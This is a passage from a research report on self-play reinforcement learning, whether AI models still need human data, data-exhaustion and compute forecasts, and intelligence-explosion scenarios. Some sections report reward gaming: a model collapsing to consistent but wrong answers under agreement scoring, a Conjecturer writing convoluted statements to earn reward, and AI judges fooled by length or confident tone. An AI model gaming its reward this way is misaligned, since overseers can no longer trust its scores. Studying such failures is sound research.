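| Off | Against the true output | Under 1% | 50–58% |
| Off | By agreement | Under 1% | 18–38% |

Without the filter, scoring by agreement taught the model to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. Within about 200 training steps, agreement in Python was almost complete and accuracy was close to zero. Scoring against the true output failed because the training pool filled with programs that had no single correct output, such as those that print a set in an order that changes from run to run. The toy language has no such programs, so the model stayed near its starting level there.

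The filter only ensures that each task has an answer, without giving the model that answer. In one filtered run that reached 67%, neither the proposer's reward nor the solver's used Python's output. Much of the rise to 67% probably came from the model learning to use existing skills more reliably.

Small failures in the filter were hard to notice. When Pu and colleagues let in 5% of the invalid programs, agreement in training began to diverge from accuracy, but test accuracy barely changed. Test accuracy was still 65% when they let in 20%, but fell to 0.4% when they let in 40%. Even then, the average over a wider set of tests was slightly above its starting level, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

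A strict filter prevented collapse but did not keep the model learning. The model improved quickly for 160 steps, then more slowly until about step 440, when it stopped improving. By then, fewer than 1% of the proposed tasks entered training, mainly because the rest were no longer at the right level of difficulty. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside, which would bring back some of the human data that self-play was meant to replace.

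### Why valid tasks stop being useful

Self-generated tasks can also get worse even when the checking is flawless. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, try to prove 3,323 statements in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a mathematical proof. The statements came mostly from existing school and undergraduate problems. For each statement that remained unproved, one copy of the model, the Conjecturer, wrote a simpler related statement. Another copy, the Solver, then attempted both.

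When the Conjecturer was rewarded only for statements that the Solver could sometimes prove, it learned to write convoluted ones. Eventually, more than 80% of its statements had conclusions that joined alternatives with "or", compared with under 10% of the targets, and the conclusions grew to almost ten times the targets' length. The statements were hard enough to earn the reward and Lean could check the proofs, but practising on them barely helped the Solver prove the targets.

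Bailey and colleagues therefore added a third copy, the Guide, which scored each statement for relevance and clarity. Over 200 rounds, the Conjecturer's statements stayed about as simple as the targets. The Guide had a modest effect on results. Extrapolating the training curves gave a final success rate of 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it, though these estimates can shift by about 1.1% depending on which training points are included.

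Showing the Conjecturer the unproved targets mattered more. Without them (and without the Guide), self-play did no better than ordinary RL on the targets alone, while the full method had a projected ceiling 7% higher. So the exercises that helped were variations on problems that people had chosen. After training on the targets and making millions of attempts, the small model had also proved more of them than a 671-billion-parameter version did in four attempts at each. Given those advantages, the result doesn't show that the small model became better at mathematics than the larger one.

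Dineen and colleagues found that variety disappeared much sooner in R-Zero. Over five rounds, nearly all the loss came between the first and second. R-Zero's penalty for repetition didn't prevent this, because the Challenger could avoid it by rewording a few kinds of question. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 averaged 38.9% on six mathematics tests before training and 39.4% after all five rounds.

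Dineen and colleagues block a different random part of the Challenger's vocabulary for each batch, so that it cannot settle on fixed phrases. With a quarter of the vocabulary blocked, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 43.8%. The 4-billion-parameter model scored only a point higher than ordinary R-Zero with 15% blocked, and almost two points lower with 25% blocked.

Blocking vocabulary did not reduce the Challenger's wrong answers. The share of questions it answered correctly fell from 56–81% in the first round to 32–39% in the last. In the final round, the larger model's Challenger wrote about 8,000 questions, of which 163 were suitably difficult and correctly answered, as judged by a stronger model. Blocking vocabulary raised that number to 325, or about 4% of the total.

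One way to keep tasks varied is to base them on human writing. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a model write complete RL environments as code, using documents from a pretraining collection as source material. With a 30-billion-parameter model, this approach beat the best fixed set of environments by an average of 5.3 points on eight tests. The paper lists the documents among the components critical to that success. Human text replaces some of the specialists who design environments here, which eases a shortage of experts but still requires human data.

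### A direct comparison with human-made tasks

Most self-play studies compare one self-play method with another. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) also compares its method with RL on a full set of human-made training tasks. It uses AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated everyday apps through code; ALFWorld, a text-based household; and ScienceWorld, a text-based science laboratory.

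In Explorer-Zero, the proposer explores the environment before it sets a task. It declares what it intends to do, does it, and saves the state of the environment at useful points and at the end. A solver then starts from the same place with only a description of the task. It gets full credit for reaching the same final state, and otherwise partial credit for each saved state it reached. The task must be possible because the proposer has already completed it, and the saved states replace the tests that a person would otherwise write.

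Partial credit was important because the solver often fails every attempt at a long task and would otherwise have nothing to learn from. By the end of training with partial credit, 22% of the solver's attempts on AppWorld earned no reward, compared with 39% when only complete success counted.

| Environment | Parameters | Before training | Self-play only | RL on human tasks | Self-play, then human tasks |
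|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 30 billion | 25.2% | 59.7% | 62.7% | 69.2% |
| ALFWorld | 4 billion | 17.1% | 85.1% | 95.7% | 98.6% |
| ScienceWorld | 4 billion | 7.0% | 42.9% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

Self-play achieved 92% of the gain from human tasks on AppWorld, 86% on ALFWorld and 84% on ScienceWorld. The three-point gap between self-play and human tasks on AppWorld is about as large as the variation between repeated evaluations of the same model. These results are better evidence for self-generated tasks than Absolute Zero's, because operating several apps is closer to paid work than predicting the output of short programs.

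Self-play followed by training on human tasks gave the best results everywhere, but some of the benefit may come from longer training, because those models had 200 steps of self-play before the 150 steps on human tasks. A run with 350 steps on human tasks would have settled this.

People still built the apps, their starting contents and the rules for comparing states. A method like this could save developers from buying many individual tasks, which vendors sell for hundreds of dollars each, but they would still need the software in which the agent practises.

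### New abilities, or better use of old ones

If RL only helps a model use what it learned in pretraining, self-play will eventually run out of things to improve, and human text will set the limit. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the methods then in use for RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) only helped models use what they had already learned. Andrew Zhao, who led the work on Absolute Zero, co-wrote the paper.

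Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Raising k can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time, and RL raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero.

| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass@1 | 5.5% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 96% | 50% |

RL has made the model far more useful to someone who asks once, but has removed a solution that the base model would probably have found in 256 attempts.

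Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several families of models in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its RL-trained version did. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result, because among the hardest school-level problems that the base model got right, 24 of 25 had at least one correct chain of reasoning. Distillation from a stronger model did add new ways of solving problems.

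Later studies have challenged the conclusion more than the measurements. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During RL, the model became able to solve some of them, including some in a test from outside the training set. As training went on, it also became unable to solve other problems it had solved before, and these losses hid the gains in the overall score. Training only on the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult tests.

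Some of those gains may be due to chance. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% probability of failing 256 times in a row, so a fresh set of attempts by the base model would probably solve a few of the "unsolvable" problems too. The rise in pass@256 above the base model is stronger evidence, because chance would not explain it.

Studies of what happens inside the models also report different results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in RL and present by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) found that RL changed the model's final outputs but not how it internally represents arithmetic errors. These results are compatible, since a model could gain some features without changing how it represents errors.

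*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) helps clarify the dispute by separating three effects of training: keeping rare solutions, making known solutions reliable and discovering new ones. Ordinary RL mostly makes known solutions reliable. The experiments on the hardest problems suggest that RL can also discover new solutions if the training tasks are suitable, and self-play is meant to automate the search for such tasks.

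Whether an ability counts as rare or missing also depends partly on how many attempts the model gets. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with enough attempts it would eventually produce a proof, as would random typing. If RL cuts the number of attempts needed to find a solution from a million to ten, it makes little practical difference whether the model could already produce it.

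### Tasks with no clear check

No program can check a business letter or a short story the way Python can check code. One option is to train without a judge. In *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote questions with hints. A second model answered each question with and without the hint, then trained to prefer the answer it had written with the hint. The first model received a larger reward when its hint made the second model less likely to give its original answer, a sign that the hint contained something the second model had not used.

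But a hint can change an answer without improving it. The mathematical guarantee for G-Zero holds only if the hinted answers are usually better, and nothing outside the models checks that they are. *G-Zero* reports gains of 3.74 points on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and 5.21 on a mathematics competition. *J-Zero* retested the method and found that it raised the average on three tests of open-ended tasks by only 1.3 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 2.1 for an 8-billion-parameter one, with performance peaking after two rounds.

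J-Zero's developers trained its judge on pairs of answers in which one was probably better. To identify the better answer without using the judge, they assumed that the Solver, which trains to answer questions, would write better answers than the Challenger, which trains only to ask them. They also assumed that an answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts of a task would be better than one written in a single attempt.

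An outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, checked these assumptions. The Solver's answers won 88% of the comparisons at first and about 66% later, as the tasks became harder. The assembled answers won only 21% in the first round, so most of those early labels were wrong. Their win rate later rose to between 70% and 80%.

Over ten rounds in which the judge was trained too, the 4-billion-parameter model's average on open-ended tasks rose from 9.6 to 20.8. With a fixed judge, progress levelled off after about three rounds and the average ended at 16.4. Training the judge therefore accounts for about 4.4 points of the 11.2-point gain. The other 6.8 points came with an off-the-shelf judge, Skywork-Reward-V2, which was trained on preference data that people had helped to select. The method therefore still relied on human data through its judge, and "zero data" describes only the tasks.

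The gains were also uneven. The model's score on AlpacaEval rose from 6.2 to 28.6, but its score on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard rose only from 0.9 to 2.2. AI models score both tests, and such judges are easy to mislead. Yu and colleagues gave nine models 150 pairs of answers in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. The models' average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54%, about what guessing would achieve. With a rubric, it rose to between 64% and 84%. Self-play on open-ended work may therefore still depend on rubrics written by experts.

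### What the mathematical proofs of 2026 show

Mathematics shows most clearly what models can do when a program can check every step. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI published a Lean version with the proof, as it described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The following month a system running an Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing theory. That proof also has a Lean certificate, and Scott Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

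No model could have copied these proofs, because nobody had written them. They support Silver and Sutton's point that a system can go beyond the human record when it doesn't have to rely on people to judge each step. A checker can also pick out one valid proof from thousands of failures, and that proof can then become training data, as AlphaProof's did.

But a proof doesn't show what data the model needed in training to be able to produce it. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models on large amounts of human text, including textbooks and research papers. Mathematicians also posed both conjectures, developed the theory around them and wrote much of the library of definitions and theorems that Lean proofs rely on. To show that human data was unnecessary, someone would have to train a model without it and get similar results.

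### Whether models still need human tasks and human text

The second condition was that human-made tasks and demonstrations no longer limit post-training. Self-play comes closest to meeting it in programming, formal mathematics and simulated software, where self-made tasks can give most of the benefit of human-made ones. Even there, the longer runs either levelled off or relied on human-made problems to guide them. On open-ended work, the best results depended on a judge already trained on human preferences.

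To test whether human tasks still limit progress in a field, researchers could give three copies of a large model the same amount of compute. One would train only on human tasks, one only on tasks it made itself, and one on both. Each would train until it stopped improving, then attempt new problems from real work in that field. If the copy trained on both did no better than the copy trained only on its own tasks, human tasks would no longer be limiting progress there. In law or medicine, experts would have to mark the answers without knowing which copy had written them.

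The third condition, that models need no human data even as a starting point, is much further from being met. Every system described so far in this section began with a pretrained model. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) describes a rare system that starts from random parameters. A generator writes programs, a computer runs them, and a learner trains to predict their output. With more compute, the learner became steadily better at predicting natural data it had never trained on, and it could pick up new patterns from a few examples.

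This suggests that some general skill at prediction can come from computation alone. But computation alone doesn't supply knowledge of the world, since you cannot learn what an English word means or how a court has ruled from the output of a random program. A system could learn such things by talking to people, but their replies would be human data.

Formal mathematics would be a fairer test of the third condition. One model would start from random parameters and the rules of logic, with no human theorems or proofs, while another would start with ordinary pretraining. Both would then practise with the same proof checker, and their total compute, including pretraining, would be equal. If the model without human text could prove as many unfamiliar theorems as the other, the condition would hold for mathematics. That result wouldn't show whether a model could learn medicine or law without human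 data, because no proof checker contains the facts of either.

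## Which data and compute forecasts change

Published experiments show that developers can get more training value from a fixed amount of human text, but not that they can train models without it. Villalobos and colleagues' median estimate, that human text will run out in 2028, leaves out most of these gains because researchers achieved them after that estimate. A short calculation adds the gains to the estimate.

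### Moving the exhaustion date

Villalobos and colleagues put the largest datasets of 2024 at about 10 trillion tokens and found that dataset sizes had grown by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, which is the same as 2.4-fold. Write D₀ for the 10 trillion tokens, S for the effective stock of 300 trillion and t for the number of years after 2024. Demand reaches the stock when

D₀ × 10^(0.38t) = S

t = log₁₀(S/D₀) / 0.38

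The stock is 30 times D₀, so t is 3.9 years, which agrees with the median date of 2028. If better training or generated text makes the stock go k times as far, the date moves back by

log₁₀(k) / 0.38 years

| k | Where the figure comes from | Delay in years | Range | New median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | Best measured result with generated text | 0.7 | 0.5–0.9 | 2028 or 2029 |
| 2 | Round number | 0.8 | 0.6–1.1 | 2029 |
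| 5.17 | Projected limit of better training | 1.9 | 1.5–2.6 | 2030 |
| 10 | Round number | 2.6 | 2.1–3.7 | 2030 or 2031 |

The range reflects uncertainty in past growth, which Villalobos and colleagues estimate at 0.27 to 0.48 orders of magnitude a year. Each gain adds more time when demand grows more slowly.

The 1.8 and 5.17 figures may not hold for the largest models. Both come from experiments with 200 million tokens of human text, while the effective stock is 300 trillion tokens, or 1.5 million times larger. The 5.17 may also count some gains twice, because the stock already includes a bonus for training on the same text several times. Kim and colleagues point out that the scaling law behind that bonus ignores the harm from too many repetitions. Their strong weight decay reduces this harm, so developers may need part of the 5.17 just to get the bonus already in the forecast.

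Even a hundredfold gain would delay the date by only 5.3 years. The date disappears only if the gain keeps growing. If k rises by g orders of magnitude a year, the formula becomes

t = log₁₀(S/D₀) / (0.38 − g)

If text goes about 1.5 times further each year (g = 0.19), t doubles to 7.8 years and the date moves to around 2032. If g reaches 0.38, demand never catches up. The web's own growth adds only about half a year, even at 10% a year (g = 0.04), the most that Villalobos and colleagues allow for.

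The gain from generated text could in principle keep growing, because the supply of such text grows with compute. But the additional tokens would have to stay useful, and the benefit of Kim and colleagues' rewritten documents had almost levelled off by the 32nd version. If larger models behave the same way, k will approach a ceiling and the forecast will again have an exhaustion date, a few years later than before.

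### Full use, slowdown and standstill

The exhaustion date is only the point at which developers run out of text to add, but people often take it to mean that progress will slow or could even stop. Tamay Besiroglu predicted a slowdown in Fortune, warning that without more data "you can't really scale up your models efficiently anymore". The 2026 warning of a "structural ceiling", which also appears on the Data Stewards website, implies that progress could stop.

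Villalobos and colleagues modelled in detail when developers would run out of human text, but they made only a simple calculation of the resulting slowdown and did not predict a halt. Progress would stop only if developers also failed to find better training methods or other useful data, and gained nothing more from post-training.

The table sets these claims against the three conditions under which human data would stop being a bottleneck.

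| Claim | Human text no longer limits pretraining | Human tasks no longer limit post-training | Models need no human data at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dataset will use the whole stock | May still happen, but would matter little | Unaffected | No reason to expect it |
| Progress will slow for lack of text | Fails | Holds for pretraining, though post-training may make up for it | Fails |
| Progress will stop for lack of text | Fails | Fails while post-training keeps improving models | Fails |

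None of the three claims would hold if developers could easily get more human text. On present evidence, developers could still use up the stock of human text around 2030, and pretraining would probably then improve models more slowly. But the self-play results in programming and mathematics are already evidence against progress stopping.

### Projected and disclosed datasets

If it grows 2.4-fold a year, a total of 10 trillion tokens in 2024 becomes 24 trillion in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026 (range: 35 trillion to 91 trillion).

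The datasets that developers have disclosed are smaller. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) says the American company Arcee AI trained its model on 17 trillion tokens, some of them synthetic. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot trained that model on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images, on top of the training of its predecessor, Kimi K2. Both papers came out in February 2026, so 2025 is the fairer year for comparison. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports the largest figures, 32 trillion tokens for the smaller version of the model and 33 trillion for the larger one, V4-Pro.

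On the projected trend, the largest dataset would have passed 33 trillion tokens in late 2025, at least half a year before DeepSeek published its paper. Starting from 33 trillion in mid-2026, demand would reach 300 trillion around the end of 2028 if it grew 2.4-fold a year, or in early 2030 if it grew 1.8-fold a year, the rate from 10 trillion to 33 trillion.

This comparison leaves out the developers that matter most, because the companies with the largest training runs generally don't publish their dataset sizes. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, so the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D gives about 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining, a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4. At the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that much compute would train a model on 5.7 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek used almost six times as many.

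If a developer used as much compute as xAI did on Grok 4, and DeepSeek's ratio of about 670 tokens per active parameter, it would process about 240 trillion tokens, or four-fifths of the effective stock. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from models that use all their parameters for every token, so it may not suit V4-Pro, and nobody outside xAI knows what ratio xAI chose. But the example shows that small disclosed datasets are weak evidence that the largest developers have plenty of text left.

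### What limits the largest training runs

Compute forecasts are based on different evidence. In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. It estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow in 2030.

| Constraint | Estimate for 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
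|---|---|---|
| Power, at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, spread across the United States | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million, counted as Nvidia H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Shortest possible time for each step of training | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The chip estimate depends mainly on how fast manufacturers can expand advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory production. Latency is a limit because a model has to process batches of data one after another, and each batch takes some minimum time however many chips share the work. Larger batches help only up to a point.

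Epoch AI considered the constraints together and concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and 400 times the estimate for Grok 4. Epoch AI expected power to run short first, then chips.

Data has by far the widest range, partly because the compute that a dataset can support grows with the square of its size under the ratio of 20. A 50-fold range in tokens therefore becomes a range of about 3,000-fold in compute. The top figure also rests on generous assumptions. The calculation starts with 6 quadrillion tokens of text, images and video, doubles them by 2030, discards 80%, and counts ten passes through the rest as ten times as much data. An earlier paper by Villalobos and colleagues, which shares three authors with this study, capped the gain from repetition at a factor of five.

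The central forecast, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, already needed more than text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run that size takes about 800 trillion tokens, but Epoch AI calculated that all the text on the indexed web would support only 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch filled the gap with images and video, assuming that an image or a second of video is worth 22 tokens. If these had turned out to be useless, the limit would have been 2.5 times lower. With training compute growing fourfold a year, developers would have run out of data about eight months before reaching the forecast size.

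Removing the data constraint altogether changes little, because power and chips still limit the largest training run to around 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That forecast doesn't depend on human data being scarce or on developers using it.

Generating data uses up some of the remaining compute. Epoch AI left generated data out of the range, but roughly estimated how much compute it would take. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with ten times the compute of its current one, which has N parameters. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the new model should be about 3.2 times as large, so training it takes 6 × 3.2N, or about 19N, operations per token. The current model can write a token in 2N operations. Epoch AI assumed that, to write text good enough for training a better model, it would reason step by step and use ten times as many operations, or 20N per token. Generating the dataset would then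 take about as much compute as training on it.

If compute grows fourfold a year, doubling the compute needed for each model delays it by six months. That delay is small compared with the benefit of an unlimited supply of data, if the method works. Epoch AI called the estimate very speculative and noted that DeepMind spent about 100 times as much compute on simulating games for AlphaGo Zero as on training the network. At that ratio, the delay would be more than three years.

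### Updates since 2024

In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, concluded that "Data won't run out by 2030, although human-generated text might". It forecast that developers would overcome a shortage of text with synthetic data, or with images, video and audio. If trends continued, the largest training runs of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of those in 2025 and need about 10 gigawatts of power. The report's most credible reasons the trends might change included a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy, but not a shortage of data.

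Later figures suggest that hardware limits may slow the growth of the largest training runs before 2030. According to Epoch AI, the length of training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but once a run would take more than about nine months, a developer does better to start later with improved chips and algorithms. On current trends, runs will reach that length around 2027. If training compute grows fivefold a year and longer runs contribute 1.4-fold of that, growth would fall to about 3.6-fold when runs stop getting longer, unless developers add chips faster.

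The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than that. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a page of its latest findings, reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months, which is equivalent to 3.3-fold growth a year. The largest runs can outgrow the total supply of chips for a while by using a bigger share of it. *AI in 2030* estimates that share at about 2.5% for each frontier run and projects that total capacity will grow 2.3-fold a year. If runs grow fourfold a year without getting longer, one run would occupy 40% of all AI chips after five years, the largest share that the 2024 study estimated a single company could obtain. At fivefold growth, it would need more chips than would exist.

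Serving users takes chips that could otherwise be used for training. The 2024 study assumed that a company could devote as much as 80% of its capacity to a large training run. Epoch AI later estimated that AI's demand for power was split about equally between training, experiments and serving users. If a company can devote only a third of its capacity to a run, its largest run is smaller by a factor of 2.4 than it would be at 80%. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that users' demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

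### The International AI Safety Report

Governments are more likely to read summaries of these forecasts than the originals. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, reports forecasts that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without reaching hard limits in energy, chips or data. It calls the availability of training data after 2030 unclear.

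This is broadly in line with the Epoch AI work it draws on, though its numbers should be read with care. It also calculates that compute would grow about 3,000-fold by 2030 if growth continued at fivefold a year. Starting from Grok 4, 125-fold growth gives a training run of about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, below the 2 × 10²⁹ that Epoch AI considered feasible, while 3,000-fold growth gives 1.5 × 10³⁰, which is above it.

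Its figure for text is harder to accept. A technical supplement puts the public internet's high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and describes training datasets as approaching that limit. Ten trillion is a thirtieth of the effective stock and close to the 2022 estimate for high-quality text, which Villalobos and colleagues replaced in 2024. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on more than three times as many tokens. Some of those may be repeated or synthetic, but a policymaker who took 10 trillion as the limit would conclude that developers had already passed it.

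The *International AI Safety Report* includes four OECD scenarios for 2030. In the scenario where progress slows, the bottlenecks include data supply, hardware, infrastructure and energy. The scenario where progress continues at its recent pace assumes no substantial limit on data before 2030.

### Why compute no longer predicts dataset size

Villalobos and colleagues used the ratio of 20 to estimate how much text developers would need for the compute they were expected to have, and Epoch AI used it to estimate how much compute the available data could support. Both calculations assume that nearly all the compute goes into a single pass over the text in a compute-optimal pretraining run, but developers now use much of their compute in other ways.

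Much of the compute that AI companies buy for research is not used to train the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' spending on research compute with the estimated cost of training their released models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and final training runs accounted for 9.6% of it. The shares at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest paid for experiments, unreleased models and the generation of synthetic data. Putting OpenAI's whole research budget into the formula for dataset size would overestimate its dataset about threefold.

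Within a final run, reinforcement learning (RL) uses compute but little human text. *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that DeepSeek's R1 model learned to reason from tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems, generating trillions of tokens of attempts at them. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, first on demonstrations and then with RL. It then distilled the specialists into a single model, which wrote its own answers and was trained to bring its predictions for each token closer to theirs.

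The effect on demand is easy to calculate. If only a share s of a run's compute goes to pretraining, the text it needs is

D = √(20sC/6)

If half the compute goes to RL, demand for text (D) falls by 29% and the exhaustion date moves back by about five months. If nine-tenths does, the delay is 1.3 years. A one-time shift therefore has the same effect as multiplying the stock of text by a fixed factor. A continuing shift has a larger effect. If compute for pretraining grew threefold a year while total compute grew fivefold, demand for text would grow only 1.7-fold a year, and the exhaustion date would move from 2028 to 2030. If all further growth went to RL, demand for text would stop rising and the stock would never run out, even if no more text were found.

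The ratio of 20 also applies to a fixed compute budget, whereas a developer short of text is limited by data. Xu and colleagues instead fix the amount of distinct text and let compute grow without limit. In that setting, a hundred times more compute does not require ten times more text.

Overtraining, by contrast, increases the amount of text needed. DeepSeek, for example, used 670 tokens per active parameter. A developer may therefore need several times more or several times less text than the ratio of 20 implies. Forecasting the date properly would require knowing how the largest developers divide their compute between pretraining and RL, and how many distinct human tokens they use.

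## Forecasts of automated AI research

Compute forecasts mostly assume that people run the research. Other forecasts describe what would happen if AI models did it instead. Each model would help build one that was better at research, so progress would speed up. The mathematician I. J. Good described this idea in 1965, in a passage quoted in Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion".

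### How research could speed itself up

Much of the debate is about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own algorithms without new chips or data centres. This would be faster and harder to govern than an explosion that required new factories, according to Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026).

Progress accelerates if each improvement speeds up research by a larger factor than it increases the work needed for the next one. Suppose each improvement makes research four times as fast, but the next one takes twice as much work. Each improvement then takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next three take 6, 3 and 1.5 months. If each improvement instead took four times as much work as the one before, every improvement would take 12 months.

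AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes such an explosion. In Transformer's summary of this kind of scenario, models first learn to do AI research. Within a few months, they generate synthetic data and RL environments for their successors and find an algorithm that learns as efficiently as people do. The new models then learn other fields mostly from synthetic data, with a little human data or real-world use to check that the algorithm works. According to Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, AI 2027 forecasts systems "vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task" within a year of fully automated coding. Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, describes hundreds of millions of automated researchers making a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

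These scenarios assume that synthetic data can train a model more capable than the one that made it, and results in programming and mathematics give this some support. The scenarios also assume that a learning algorithm developed mainly on digital tasks will work on everything else, but there is much less evidence for this.

### Davidson's argument that data shortages only slow the explosion

Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, has examined the data problem in the most detail, in the September 2026 essay that separates shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. Davidson expects that models will first become as good as people at AI research, that a software intelligence explosion will follow, and that AI will then learn thousands of other jobs.

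Forethought's essay concedes that a lack of data might cause significant delay in the first phase. Developers have plenty of code but few records of good research judgement, such as how an expert decides which experiment to run next. If skills learned through RL continue to transfer poorly to new tasks, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of the job. Davidson does not estimate how long this delay would last.

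The second phase starts when a company would make about as much progress with only its AI models as with only its human researchers. Davidson very roughly estimates that overall AI progress would then be about twice as fast as with human researchers alone, because the researchers and models together could do perhaps ten times as much thinking.

Davidson doesn't expect a shortage in the quantity of data during this phase. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion extrapolate improvements in efficiency, which let developers reach the same abilities with less compute and less data. Researchers also need to run more experiments, but they can reuse the same data in each one.

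Data quality is a bigger problem. When developers filter out bad web pages, pay former bankers to build financial models or have an AI rebuild existing software, they are drawing on skill that people already have. Once models are better than the best experts, that skill can't improve them further. Developers then have to construct better examples than any in the training data, for instance by running a model for a long time on each one, which uses scarce compute. Davidson thinks such examples can be made, because human experts can already set problems that no person could solve, as long as someone can verify the solutions.

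The coverage problem comes from new techniques. Models learn today's methods from the millions of posts, tutorials and programs people have written about them, but no such writing exists for a method a model has just invented. The model could add its own paper to the next model's training data, but one paper won't teach much to a system that learns from 100,000 to a million times more tokens than a person ever processes. The model would have to generate many varied examples, or developers would have to find ways for models to learn from fewer. Davidson calls this extra work the "paradigm tax".

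Both problems slow progress, but Davidson argues that they slow each step by roughly the same proportion. Once models are above human level, neither the first improvement nor the second can draw on human expertise, so if the second would have been faster than the first, it still is. In Davidson's example, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With these problems, the steps would take 6 months and 1.5 months. Davidson would be surprised if data problems made the intelligence explosion more than twice as long.

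The essay also suggests reasons the handicap could be smaller. The paradigm tax would disappear once models could master a new idea from a few examples. And if data has already been getting harder to improve as it approaches expert level, past trends already include some of the slowdown. Developers have been buying expert data for some time, so if software progress hasn't slowed in the fields that data covers, reaching the limit may have little effect.

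### How fast the handicap can grow

The table applies different handicaps to the steps of 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months.

| Handicap | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 22.5 months |
| Each step takes 50% longer | 18 | 9 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 33.75 months |
| Multiplier grows by half each time (×1, ×1.5, ×2.25, ×3.375) | 12 | 9 | 6.75 | 5.1 | 32.8 months |
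| Multiplier doubles each time (×1, ×2, ×4, ×8) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 months |

Davidson's conclusion follows if the handicap is constant. If it doubles at every step, it cancels the acceleration completely. In between, progress accelerates but less sharply. If each step would otherwise take a fraction *a* of the time of the one before, and the handicap multiplies by *g* each time, progress accelerates only when

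a × g < 1

Here *a* is ½, so acceleration ends when *g* reaches 2. In Davidson's example, the second step takes a quarter as long as the first, so the handicap would have to quadruple to end the acceleration.

It might grow, because a model's second invention may build on its first, so less and less of what the next model needs to know will be in human writing. Better examples may also take more thinking to produce, which leaves less compute for experiments. In the theorem-proving study by Bailey and colleagues, which used a small model, self-play beat ordinary RL only when the model could see problems that people had chosen. But better models should learn new ideas from fewer examples. Davidson expects them eventually to be better at this than people, since thousands of copies can read everything about a new technique and practise it in parallel.

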